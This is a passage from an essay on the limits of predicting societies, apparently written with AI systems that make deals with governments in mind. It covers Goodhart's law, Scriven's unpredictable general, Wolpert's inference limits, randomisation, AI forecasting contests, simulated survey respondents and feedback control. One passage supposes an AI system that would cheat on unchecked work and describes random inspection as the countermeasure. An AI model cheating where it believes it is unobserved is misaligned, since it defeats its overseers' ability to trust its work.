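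Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial remedy for yes-or-no questions where the forecast has only limited influence. They can design scoring rules that make the highest-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as they like. They proved that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible answers. Rewarding an AI system for accurate public forecasts is therefore not enough to make it honest, and even an honest system may have to choose among several forecasts that would each be true if announced.

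### Keeping a forecast private

An AI system deciding whether to accept a deal doesn't have to publish its forecast. People can't react to a forecast that the system neither shares nor acts on. But *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* notes that a predictor can be the user of its own forecast, and a predictor that relies on its forecast may still change the outcome.

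This doesn't always create a fixed-point problem. Suppose the system can accept or refuse a deal, and people see only its choice. It can estimate how likely they are to keep their promise if it accepts. If the estimate is 85% and the threshold for relying on the promise is 80%, it should accept. The 85% already accounts for people's reaction to the acceptance, and they never learn the figure.

The problem returns if the system's actions reveal its forecast. Suppose it requires a larger escrow deposit when it predicts that a broken promise is more likely. People can then estimate the forecast from the size of the deposit. They might resent the distrust and become less willing to pay, or work harder to prove they are reliable. The system therefore has to choose a deposit that will still be appropriate after people react to it.

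Acting on a pattern repeatedly can also destroy it. Patomäki recounts how British officials thought they could use a steady relationship between the money supply, incomes and interest rates to manage the economy. The relationship broke down after banking reforms in 1971. The economist Charles Goodhart drew the general lesson, now known as Goodhart's law, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Patomäki doubts that the British case illustrates this law, because the reforms gave banks new reasons to lend whether or not officials were using the relationship. Robert Lucas similarly argued in 1976 that a change of policy changes people's expectations, and therefore the relationships economists use to make forecasts.

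For promises, the pattern might be that governments with an independent oversight board nearly always keep them. If AI systems then made deals only with those governments, governments that didn't intend to keep their promises would have a reason to set up a board. Having a board would become a worse sign of reliability, even though nobody had published a forecast. One system making one deal would hardly cause this, but thousands of copies of the same system might, because people could compare the deals the copies accepted and work out what they were looking for.

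## A predictor inside the world, and people who choose to be unpredictable

People who react to a forecast usually aren't trying to make it wrong. The farmers who planted less wheat after hearing of a glut only wanted a better price. But generals and poker players do want to defeat whoever is predicting them, and so might a society that distrusted a superintelligence. Some philosophers have argued that such people can be impossible to predict even when the prediction is kept secret from them. Others have looked for limits on any predictor that is itself part of the world it predicts.

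### Tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked the idea that history follows laws that let people predict its next stages. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the short argument from Popper's 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. The first premise is that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and the second is that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. He defended the second premise by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, anyone who had worked out in 1957 how the internet would function would already have had that knowledge in 1957.

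Popper admitted that this was not a proof, and later published a longer argument that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results. The basic difficulty is that if a computer works out on Monday what it will conclude on Friday, it has already reached that conclusion on Monday. Takács traces the idea to articles Popper published in 1950, and concludes from it that an omniscient predictor can't exist.

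Popper himself drew a narrower conclusion, that the argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. A superintelligence might already know what human scientists will discover by 2047, in which case those discoveries would not be future knowledge for it. Its own later discoveries still would be, and they could affect a society that learned of them. But a modeler can allow for discoveries without knowing what they are, for example by checking how often new inventions have upset similar promises in the past.

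The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes Popper's separate argument that success in predicting eclipses gives no reason to expect success in predicting revolutions. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same motions, but societies are neither isolated nor repetitive. Popper also warned against treating trends as laws, since a trend can end when the conditions behind it change. This is a good reason to distrust an unqualified prediction about 2047, but a weaker objection to a modeler that only gives odds and includes the chance that the trend will end.

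### Doing the opposite

Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that a forecast can fail even if the forecaster keeps it secret. Suppose a general can attack in the north or the south. An attack the enemy expects is worth 8 in the north and 5 in the south, and surprise adds 10 in either place. The general therefore gains more from surprise than from choosing the better place. Scriven calls such a person "contrapredictive".

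The argument assumes that the general is contrapredictive, chooses rationally and can make either attack. The general must also know all the information the enemy's predictor is using and have time to work out what follows from it. If that information implied an attack in the north, the general would work this out and attack in the south, and vice versa. So the information implies either a false forecast or no forecast. The enemy can't avoid this by keeping the forecast secret, because the general can reconstruct it.

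The predictor can still succeed if the general lacks some of the predictor's information. Scriven advises saving this advantage until the gain is very large, because acting on secret information tends to reveal it. One person also can't defeat every predictor, because if one predicts north and another predicts south, one of them will be right.

Few collective decisions fit the argument well. Most voters care more about the result than about proving a forecaster wrong, and a government that wants an AI system to trust its promise wants the system to predict its behavior correctly. But Scriven points out that one rich contrarian could make an exact forecast of a whole group's behavior wrong.

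Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that the argument assumes, without saying so, that the predictor and the general can both do enough calculation. The predictor has to allow for the general's reasoning, and the general has to reproduce the predictor's, so how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose each needs 10% more steps than the other can perform. If the general can perform 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,100, but if the predictor can perform 1,100, the general needs 1,210. However many steps each can perform, at least one of them will have too few.

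If the predictor can finish its calculation but the general can't, the general can't discover the forecast in time to defy it, so the forecast can be correct. If the predictor can't finish, it has to guess, but this shows only that it needed more computing power. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that both can finish the "Compatibility Premise" and see no reason to accept it. Without that premise, Scriven's argument shows that every predictor could meet someone it can't predict, but not that someone could be unpredictable to every predictor.

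Lewis and Richardson argue that it wouldn't help the general to postpone the attack until the calculation was done, because a predictor with the same freedom would also keep calculating and neither would ever stop. They also don't accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

Their reply matters a great deal when the predictor is a superintelligence, because the superintelligence would presumably be the side that finished its calculation. People could ask another AI system of similar ability to reconstruct the forecast, but they would have to trust that system. If the superintelligence announced its forecast, people could do the opposite without calculating anything.

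### Devices that predict each other

The physicist David Wolpert proved limits that don't depend on anyone's motives. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, defines a device as anything that can be set up in various ways and then answers yes or no. Let u be a complete history of the world, X(u) the way the device is set up in that history, and Y(u) its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be the quantity to be predicted, such as the winner of an election. The device can infer Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that

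whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise.

For each candidate, some setup of the device must guarantee a correct answer to "Will this candidate win?"

Every device fails on some question. If it is asked "Will your answer be no?", both yes and no are wrong. Wolpert also gives a version about the outside world. Each state of the world in which the device answers yes at 11 o'clock will lead to some state at noon. The device is asked whether the world at noon will be outside the set of those noon states. It can't answer correctly, even if the world is deterministic, its computing power is unlimited and someone has programmed the right answer into it.

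Wolpert also proved that two devices can't infer each other if each can be set up in any way regardless of how the other is set up. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and asks Alice whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right.

So no modeler is guaranteed to answer every question about a world that contains it, but any particular political question may still be answerable. Wolpert proved that for any given quantity, some device could infer it, and wrote that the limits, though unavoidable, are often not relevant. Alice may be able to predict Bob perfectly as long as Bob can't predict her perfectly. The theorem is also consistent with the FairBot programs, which cooperate after reading each other's code. If each program predicts only whether the other will output yes, both can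 output yes and be right.

The limits become weaker still when a modeler only needs to be right most of the time. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) defines accuracy as the chance of a right answer minus the chance of a wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a coin toss. If the questions that make Bob and Alice clash rarely come up together, both can have an accuracy close to 1. But if Bob and Alice can each be set up in two ways, and two independent fair coins decide which, the product of their accuracies can't exceed 1/4. Both could still have an accuracy of 0.5, which means being right 75% of the time.

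None of these arguments rules out an accurate forecast that the people it describes never learn. A modeler may already know what people have yet to discover, and may have information or computing power they lack. If it keeps its forecast from them and they can't reconstruct it, they can't deliberately defy it.

### When there is no shortcut

A modeler still has to calculate its forecast before the event happens. Some systems have a shortcut that makes this easy. One is the chaotic doubling rule, which repeatedly doubles a number and drops the whole-number part. A modeler can find the value eight steps after 0.3 without calculating the seven values in between. Multiplying 0.3 by 2⁸ gives 76.8, and dropping the 76 leaves 0.8. The rule is hard to forecast only when the starting number is uncertain.

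For other systems, even when the starting state is perfectly known, there may be no known way to predict the outcome faster than following every step. Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. One of his examples is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook proved that, with the right starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so no general method can determine for every starting row whether a given pattern will ever appear. Computer scientists have also proved that some problems can't be solved in far fewer steps than the known methods take, but nobody has proved this about the behaviour of a society.

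A modeler doesn't need a shortcut if its simulation runs faster than the real system. Conventional weather models calculate the weather step by step but finish well before it happens. This would be much harder for a society if a useful simulation needed about as much computation as all its people and machines perform. Even then, there might be a shortcut for predicting totals or averages when there is none for predicting individuals, just as average traffic on a road can be predictable when daily traffic is chaotic.

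Game theory offers a different kind of shortcut. A modeler could calculate an equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy, instead of simulating how people reach a decision. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. But in 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding one is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a large class of problems for which computer scientists know no generally fast method. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to games with only two players.

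These worst-case results mean that some games are probably very hard to solve, but they don't show that political games are among them. Two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss are easy to solve, and the rules of political games often exclude most of the possible moves.

Another reason not to read too much into these hardness results is that a parliament is unlikely to have found an equilibrium that is too hard for a superintelligence to find. Its members will be following habits, party instructions and rough guesses, and the modeler has to predict those. The difficulty of finding equilibria is therefore stronger evidence that equilibrium describes politics poorly than that politics can't be forecast.

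### Matching pennies

People who can't outcalculate a predictor can still randomise. In the game of matching pennies, a chooser and a predictor each pick heads or tails. The predictor wins if the two picks match, and the chooser wins if they differ. Suppose the chooser picks heads with probability q and the predictor guesses heads with probability g, with neither knowing the other's pick. The predictor wins with probability

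gq + (1 − g)(1 − q).

If q is 0.5, this equals 0.5 whatever g is, so a superintelligence would do no better than a child. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and no forecast could have a better expected score. If q is 0.6, the predictor can guess heads every time and win 60% of the rounds.

When someone picks at random among n equally likely options, a predictor has a 1/n chance of being right, so more options make the choice harder to predict. Scriven gives a Cold War example in which a defender can protect one city with a 75% chance of success by concentrating all its missiles there. If the attacker picks at random between two cities, the defence succeeds 37.5% of the time. With five cities, the figure falls to 15%.

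The odds have to be even given everything the predictor knows, including the chooser's past moves. Someone who alternates between heads and tails picks each half the time but is perfectly predictable. Someone who switches after 60% of their picks also chooses heads half the time in the long run, but a predictor that always predicts a switch will win 60% of the rounds.

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who try to invent a random sequence in their heads switch too often and avoid long runs, apparently because a run of five heads doesn't look random to them. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs built simple machines that played matching pennies against people. The machines looked for patterns in what players did after winning or losing, and won more than half the time. Experience helps people randomise, but perhaps not enough to make them unpredictable.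 The economists Mark Walker and John Wooders reported in 2001 that top tennis players won about equally often when serving to the left and to the right, as good randomising requires, but still changed direction too often.

The evidence suggests that people, at least without training or aids, can't easily invent a mental procedure as unpredictable as a roulette wheel, although Scriven thought this was fairly easy. A superintelligence would presumably find more patterns than a machine from the 1950s did.

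### Drawing lots

Instead of trying to imitate chance, a chooser can use a physical source of randomness, such as tossing a coin, rolling a die or drawing a numbered ball, and act on the result. A modeler that could measure the toss precisely enough might predict it, so Scriven suggests a quantum device, whose output is unpredictable even in principle on the usual understanding of physics. An ordinary computer program is a worse choice because it follows fixed rules, so anyone who knows the program and its starting number can reproduce its output.

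How a random draw is carried out matters as much as the device used. In the American draft lottery of 1969, officials drew capsules containing birth dates to decide the order in which young men would be called up. They had mixed the capsules badly, and men born late in the year tended to be called up earlier. Timing matters too, because a modeler may be able to find out the result of a draw held a week before the decision.

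Groups that don't trust each other can produce a fair result. Each tosses a coin in secret, they all reveal their coins together, and the outcome depends on whether the number of heads is even. If at least one coin is fair and independent of the others, the outcome is 50–50, even if all the other groups cheated.

When a country chooses its decision-makers by lot, their decision can still be predictable. Ancient Athens filled its juries and many of its offices this way, which made it hard to know whom to bribe. But suppose a country draws 101 jurors at random from a population in which 60% favour keeping a promise. The chance that a majority of the jurors favours keeping it is about 98%, so the modeler can predict the verdict without knowing who the jurors are. To make the verdict unpredictable, the country would have to decide it by coin toss and obey the result. Whether politicians would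 obey a result they disliked is another human decision, which the modeler could try to predict.

Randomising also has a drawback, because a society can't make the same decision both reliable and hard to predict. If a society keeps a promise with probability p, and the modeler can't learn anything that improves on those odds, the modeler's best guess is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. At 50%, the society is as unpredictable as it can be, but relying on its promise is worthwhile only if the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. At 95%, a modeler that needs 90% reliability can rely on the promise, but it will also guess correctly 95% of the time.

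A society can, however, make some decisions predictable and leave others to chance. It could commit firmly to paying an AI system for honest work and draw lots to decide which parts of the work to inspect. The system could then count on the payment without knowing where it could safely cheat.

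## How far greater capability has helped: forecasting contests and simulated people

Few political questions involve a general planning a surprise or a government that decides by coin toss. People have competed for decades to give the best odds on more ordinary questions, such as whether a president will still be in office in June, and AI systems have recently joined them. Everyone in these contests can read the same public news, so a better score comes mostly from finding the relevant news and reasoning well about it. The contests therefore show how much of the learning error greater capability can remove.

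### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from political and economic experts, and published the results in 2005. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* recounts that the experts did no better on long-term political questions than people who simply read newspapers. The most confident pundits did worst, according to Flahavan in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

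The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took this as evidence that long-term political forecasting is impossible, because history depends on too many accidents. They asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

For shorter horizons, at least, the experts' accuracy was well below the limit. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, launched a series of forecasting tournaments. Tetlock's team found a small group of volunteers who consistently did much better than the rest, and called them superforecasters. At the end of the first year their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.125, compared with 0.185 for the other participants (both halved here, because the tournament used a scale from 0 to 2). Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other people's forecasts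 100 days ahead. They also beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified reports.

Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects they forecast. When one was asked whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium, the forecaster began by listing what would have to happen for the answer to be yes and what would make it no. If people like this can beat analysts who have secret information, much of the analysts' error must have been learning error.

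Practice improves judgment only if people find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. The psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters among the professions with good judgment and intelligence analysts among those with poor judgment, and attributed the difference largely to feedback. An AI system can practise on thousands of questions that are settled within weeks, but it has few 20-year forecasts to learn from, because hardly anyone in 2006 wrote down the odds that particular promises due in 2026 would be kept.

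### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. A program generates half of them from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as the probability of the event.

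In October 2025 the best AI system, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, was still clearly less accurate than the superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had caught up by July 2026. The best one, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several language models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. On the market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

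Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions once. They worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and in randomised trials teams did better than individuals. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the organisers have to adjust the scores for difficulty. Some questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, also have little to do with politics.

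Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts its main point, that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers get many attempts. When hundreds of systems compete, the top one probably owes its rank partly to luck.

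### The Metaculus contests

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by giving people and AI systems ("bots") the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest that ran from January to April 2026. The 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their records, and they answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half and could not see what the professionals had said.

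To form a team of bots, the organisers took the ten that did best on the questions the professionals had not answered. Luck on the shared questions therefore could not affect the selection. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. If b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and p is the probability that the professionals gave to it, the bots' score is

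100 × ln(b/p).

The score is 0 if the teams did equally well and negative if the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome a probability of 41% when the professionals gave it 50%. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question over the summer, equivalent to giving the actual outcome 50.13% when the bots gave it 50%. If the teams were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935).

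A high p-value alone doesn't show that two teams are equal, because a small or noisy sample also produces one. The confidence interval for the spring contest, −4.9 to 2.4, is more informative. It suggests that the bots were probably no more than about 5% worse than the professionals and no more than about 2% better. The best forecasters were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

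*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) shows where one system's accuracy came from. On 64 live market questions, with the market prices hidden, the system had a Brier score of 0.10 when it could search for news and 0.36 when it couldn't, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The other gains required no new facts. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single forecast scored 0.118 and the average of ten scored 0.114. Language models' forecasts tend to stay too close to 50%, so the researchers then multiplied the logarithm of the odds by √3, which turns a forecast of 70% into 81%. This lowered the score to about 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111.

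(The ForecastBench questions were already settled when the researchers ran this test, so a search could have revealed an answer. They estimated that this affected 1.65% of search results and that it made little difference to the score.)

These contests test short-range forecasting. The spring questions on Metaculus were all about events that would be settled by the end of May, so a level score there is weak evidence of skill at forecasting a payment due in 20 years.

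### Can AI systems beat the market?

An AI system's forecasts can be judged by whether they match those of a group of people, or by whether they add information that the market price doesn't already reflect. Prices and crowd forecasts are hard to beat. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions. Forecasts on four platforms generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

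ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question, as it stood ten days before forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what an entrant would score by copying that price. On the benchmark's index, where answering 50% every time scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, copying scores 70.9. The organisers' own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than copying it. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5 came close to copying, since its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

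Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market. After correcting for the number of comparisons, 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better. The test was slightly harsh because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price that entrants saw. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and each appears to beat it if tested alone. Dominus argues that testing these two alone is fair because other people had already singled them out. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi's system, which had attracted attention because it led the same leaderboard.

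In a harder test, AIA Forecaster made forecasts at five dates for each of 322 actively traded markets in politics, economics and technology. It was less accurate overall than the market, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.111 (lower is better). But a weighted average that put about a third of the weight on the AI system and the rest on the market price scored 0.106, better than either alone. The system's forecasts evidently contained some information that the prices did not.

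Some developers say their systems beat the market. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays one founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. A trader can make money without forecasting better than the market on average, because it can choose to bet only where it is most confident that the price is wrong. Founders whose systems lost money also have less reason to talk about it, so stories like this can't show how often AI systems succeed.

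Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. A 92% forecast has a Brier score of only 0.006 when the event happens, so the superforecasters could improve on the market's score only slightly.

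### Is there much room above the best people?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predict in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They expect much of the remaining error to be irreducible.

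The contests so far are consistent with the prediction that AI will stop near the level of trained people. The Metaculus professionals worked much as Narayanan and Kapoor specify, and the bots had drawn level with them without clearly moving ahead. But the bots were far behind in the middle of 2025, and the prediction can only fail once AI has reached that level, so it is only now starting to be tested.

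Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a similar argument by Daniel Reeves and responds to it. A 2010 study that Reeves co-wrote found that prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models when forecasting American football games, and 6% less when forecasting film revenues. If a whole market improves on simple models by so little, those models may already be close to the best possible.

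One objection is that sports leagues work hard to make games unpredictable, for example by capping what teams can spend on players. In the football data, the market's advantage over the simple model was half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how often each had won. Reeves and colleagues anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing one, where the market still had only a small advantage. But geopolitical questions do seem more predictable than games. Sports markets improved on a 50% guess by only 0.04 Brier points, while the Metaculus professionals improved on it by 0.13.

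Astral Codex Ten gives a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best people, and offers three rough guesses about how far. Each guess bases the size of AI's eventual lead on another case. The results are the average probabilities that the best possible AI would give to events that a market puts at 50% and that then happen.

These averages can be translated into individual forecasts. Suppose the AI is calibrated and its forecasts P for such questions average 0.5, with variance V. Its average forecast for the events that happen is then

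E[P²]/E[P] = 0.5 + 2V.

An average of 62% therefore means a variance of 0.06, which the AI could produce by answering 74% to half the questions and 26% to the other half.

| Assumed lead of AI over the best people | Average forecast for events that happen | Individual forecasts that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| As large as prediction markets' lead over simple models | 54% | 36% or 64% |
| As large as the best forecasting team's lead over ordinary superforecasters | 56% | 33% or 67% |
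| As large as chess programs' lead over human champions | 62% | 26% or 74% |

Even in the bottom row, a modeler that needs 90% confidence before relying on a promise would not rely on one. But an AI that knew the answer to 24% of these questions for certain, and nothing about the rest, would also average 62%. If it could choose among many promises, it could rely only on the ones it was sure of.

Some questions may be easier to predict than a football game. Astral Codex Ten suggests that someone who fully understood AI and economics could predict almost with certainty whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. This seems too optimistic, since the answer also depends on the laws people pass before then.

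### Why level scores don't reveal the ceiling

A forecaster's expected Brier score is the sum of irreducible error, which nobody could remove, and learning error, which comes from poor reasoning. A contest measures only the total. A score of 0.12 could be 0.11 irreducible error and 0.01 learning error, or 0.04 irreducible error and 0.08 learning error. If people and AI systems both score 0.12, they may both be close to the limit, or they may be making equally large mistakes. Tetlock's experts and newspaper readers also scored about the same, and superforecasters then did much better, though on shorter-range questions.

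There is also some direct evidence that neither the market nor AIA Forecaster has reached the limit. Combining their forecasts lowered the error from 0.111 to 0.106, which would have been impossible if either had already made the best possible use of their combined information. The improvement is small, but it came from a simple weighted average, and a better method might reduce the error further.

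Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question, but it still fails on some web pages that people can read easily. He takes such simple faults as a sign that AI forecasters are not close to the limit of their ability.

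Researchers could measure a ceiling on forecasting accuracy directly if they could run the same events many times. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the organisers of ForecastBench are using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations over thousands of simulated years. The organisers can save a game, continue it many times from the same point, and see the range of outcomes.

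Suppose a forecaster must predict whether one civilisation will conquer its neighbour, and the researchers replay the game 1,000 times from the saved position. The conquest happens in 640 replays, so the best forecast from that position is about 64%, and the irreducible error is 0.64 × 0.36, or 0.230. A forecaster that said 50% would have an expected score of 0.250, so its learning error would be 0.020. A single game could never separate these two parts. By repeating this for hundreds of saved positions, the researchers could measure how far people and AI systems are from the best possible score, and whether the gap grows as they forecast further ahead.

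The ceiling would still depend on what the replays hold fixed. If the computer controlled every player by fixed rules and the saved file also fixed the game's random numbers, every replay would end the same way, and a forecaster with all that information could predict the outcome perfectly. Nobody knows whether chance matters as much in Freeciv as in politics. But the method would at least test, in one complicated world with wars and alliances, the claim that trained people are already close to the ceiling.

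The organisers mainly want to test conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens. An AI system considering a deal needs a conditional forecast of whether people will pay if it accepts. About a year before Alexander wrote, the organisers had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

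### When the past is a poor guide

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and assume that most things will stay as they are. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world changes slowly most of the time. This approach stops working well when something starts to change quickly.

In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these mathematics problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025, a rate of about 4% a year, so 5% was a natural forecast from the historical rate. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

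A single surprise doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in the same direction are hard to explain as bad luck. On this question at least, the AI forecasters made the same mistake as the people, despite having done well in contests.

Some people avoided the mistake by extending the trends in AI capabilities and taking the results seriously. This method has worked much less well for politics, where there are few smooth trends to extend. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario written in 2021, and finds that most of its technical forecasts held up but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not.

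A promise to an AI system would come due in a society that AI had already changed, perhaps a great deal. The record of past alliances or governments might then be as misleading as the record of the Millennium problems was, and a modeler could not tell from its recent contest scores how much to distrust that record.

### Simulated people

A more ambitious approach is to simulate the people who will make the decision. Researchers have tried a simple version by giving a language model information about a real person and asking it to answer questions as that person would.

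In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues arranged two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had a language model simulate each person from the transcript. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the simulated people gave the same answers as the real ones about 69% of the time. When the real people answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. The simulation was therefore about 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers.

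Agreement can be high even if a simulation predicts the most common answer for everybody. Correlation is a stricter measure because it shows whether the simulation predicts higher answers for the people who gave higher answers.

In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested "digital twins", language models supplied with a person's earlier answers to hundreds of questions. Across 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was about 0.2. Squaring this gives an R² of about 0.04, in the same range as the best forecasts of layoffs and evictions in the Fragile Families Challenge. Part of the shortfall arises because people answer the same question differently when asked again, which no simulation could predict.

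Simulations of choices in laboratory tasks have done better. A team led by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In results published in 2025, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments used for the comparison. But Centaur was given each person's earlier choices in the same task, often made only seconds before, and nobody has a similar record for a minister deciding whether to release a payment.

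Averages are easier to predict here too. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects on people's average answers. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was just as high for unpublished experiments, whose results the model could not have memorized. But GPT-4 tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

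Peng and colleagues found that the twins' detailed personal data improved predictions of how people differ, but didn't much improve predictions of the average answer.

All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But simulating more voters can't correct a model's mistakes, because all the voters come from the same model and share them. When Leah von der Heyde and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to vote as German survey respondents in the 2017 election, it chose the Greens and the Left too often.

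The twins' answers also varied less than real people's, which can make a prediction wrong when people copy each other. In Granovetter's crowd, a small change in how widely people's thresholds vary can determine whether a riot spreads. A simulation that got the average threshold exactly right but made people about 3% too similar would fail to predict the riot.

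## Predicting a society and steering it

The main objection to treating unpredictability as a limit on a superintelligence is that an AI system can act as well as predict. It can talk to voters, offer money or propose a law. A system that only observes has to foresee everything that could cause a promise to be broken, but one that can steer events as they happen doesn't need to know years ahead how they would have gone otherwise.

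Much of the argument has been about pinball. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. Heninger concluded that chaos limits the skill of any player, however intelligent. But Heninger also noted that good players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and return it. This means they can score highly without predicting 12 bounces.

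### How small corrections replace a long forecast

Suppose someone stands a pole on their palm, and its tilt doubles every quarter of a second while they keep their hand still. If they can set the pole upright only to within 0.1 degrees, it can tilt past 25 degrees in two seconds. To keep it under 25 degrees for a minute, they would have to set it upright to within about 10^−71 degrees.

Now suppose they look at the pole every quarter of a second, judge its tilt to within 0.1 degrees, and move their hand to cancel the tilt they see. Each correction leaves at most 0.1 degrees of tilt, which grows to 0.2 before the next one. This method, called feedback control, lets them keep the pole up until they get tired.

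In general, let m be the largest error in measuring how far a system is from its target, λ the rate at which deviations grow, and τ the time between corrections. If each correction cancels the measured deviation, the remaining deviation never exceeds me^(λτ), apart from any new shocks. To keep it below a tolerable limit Δ, the controller needs

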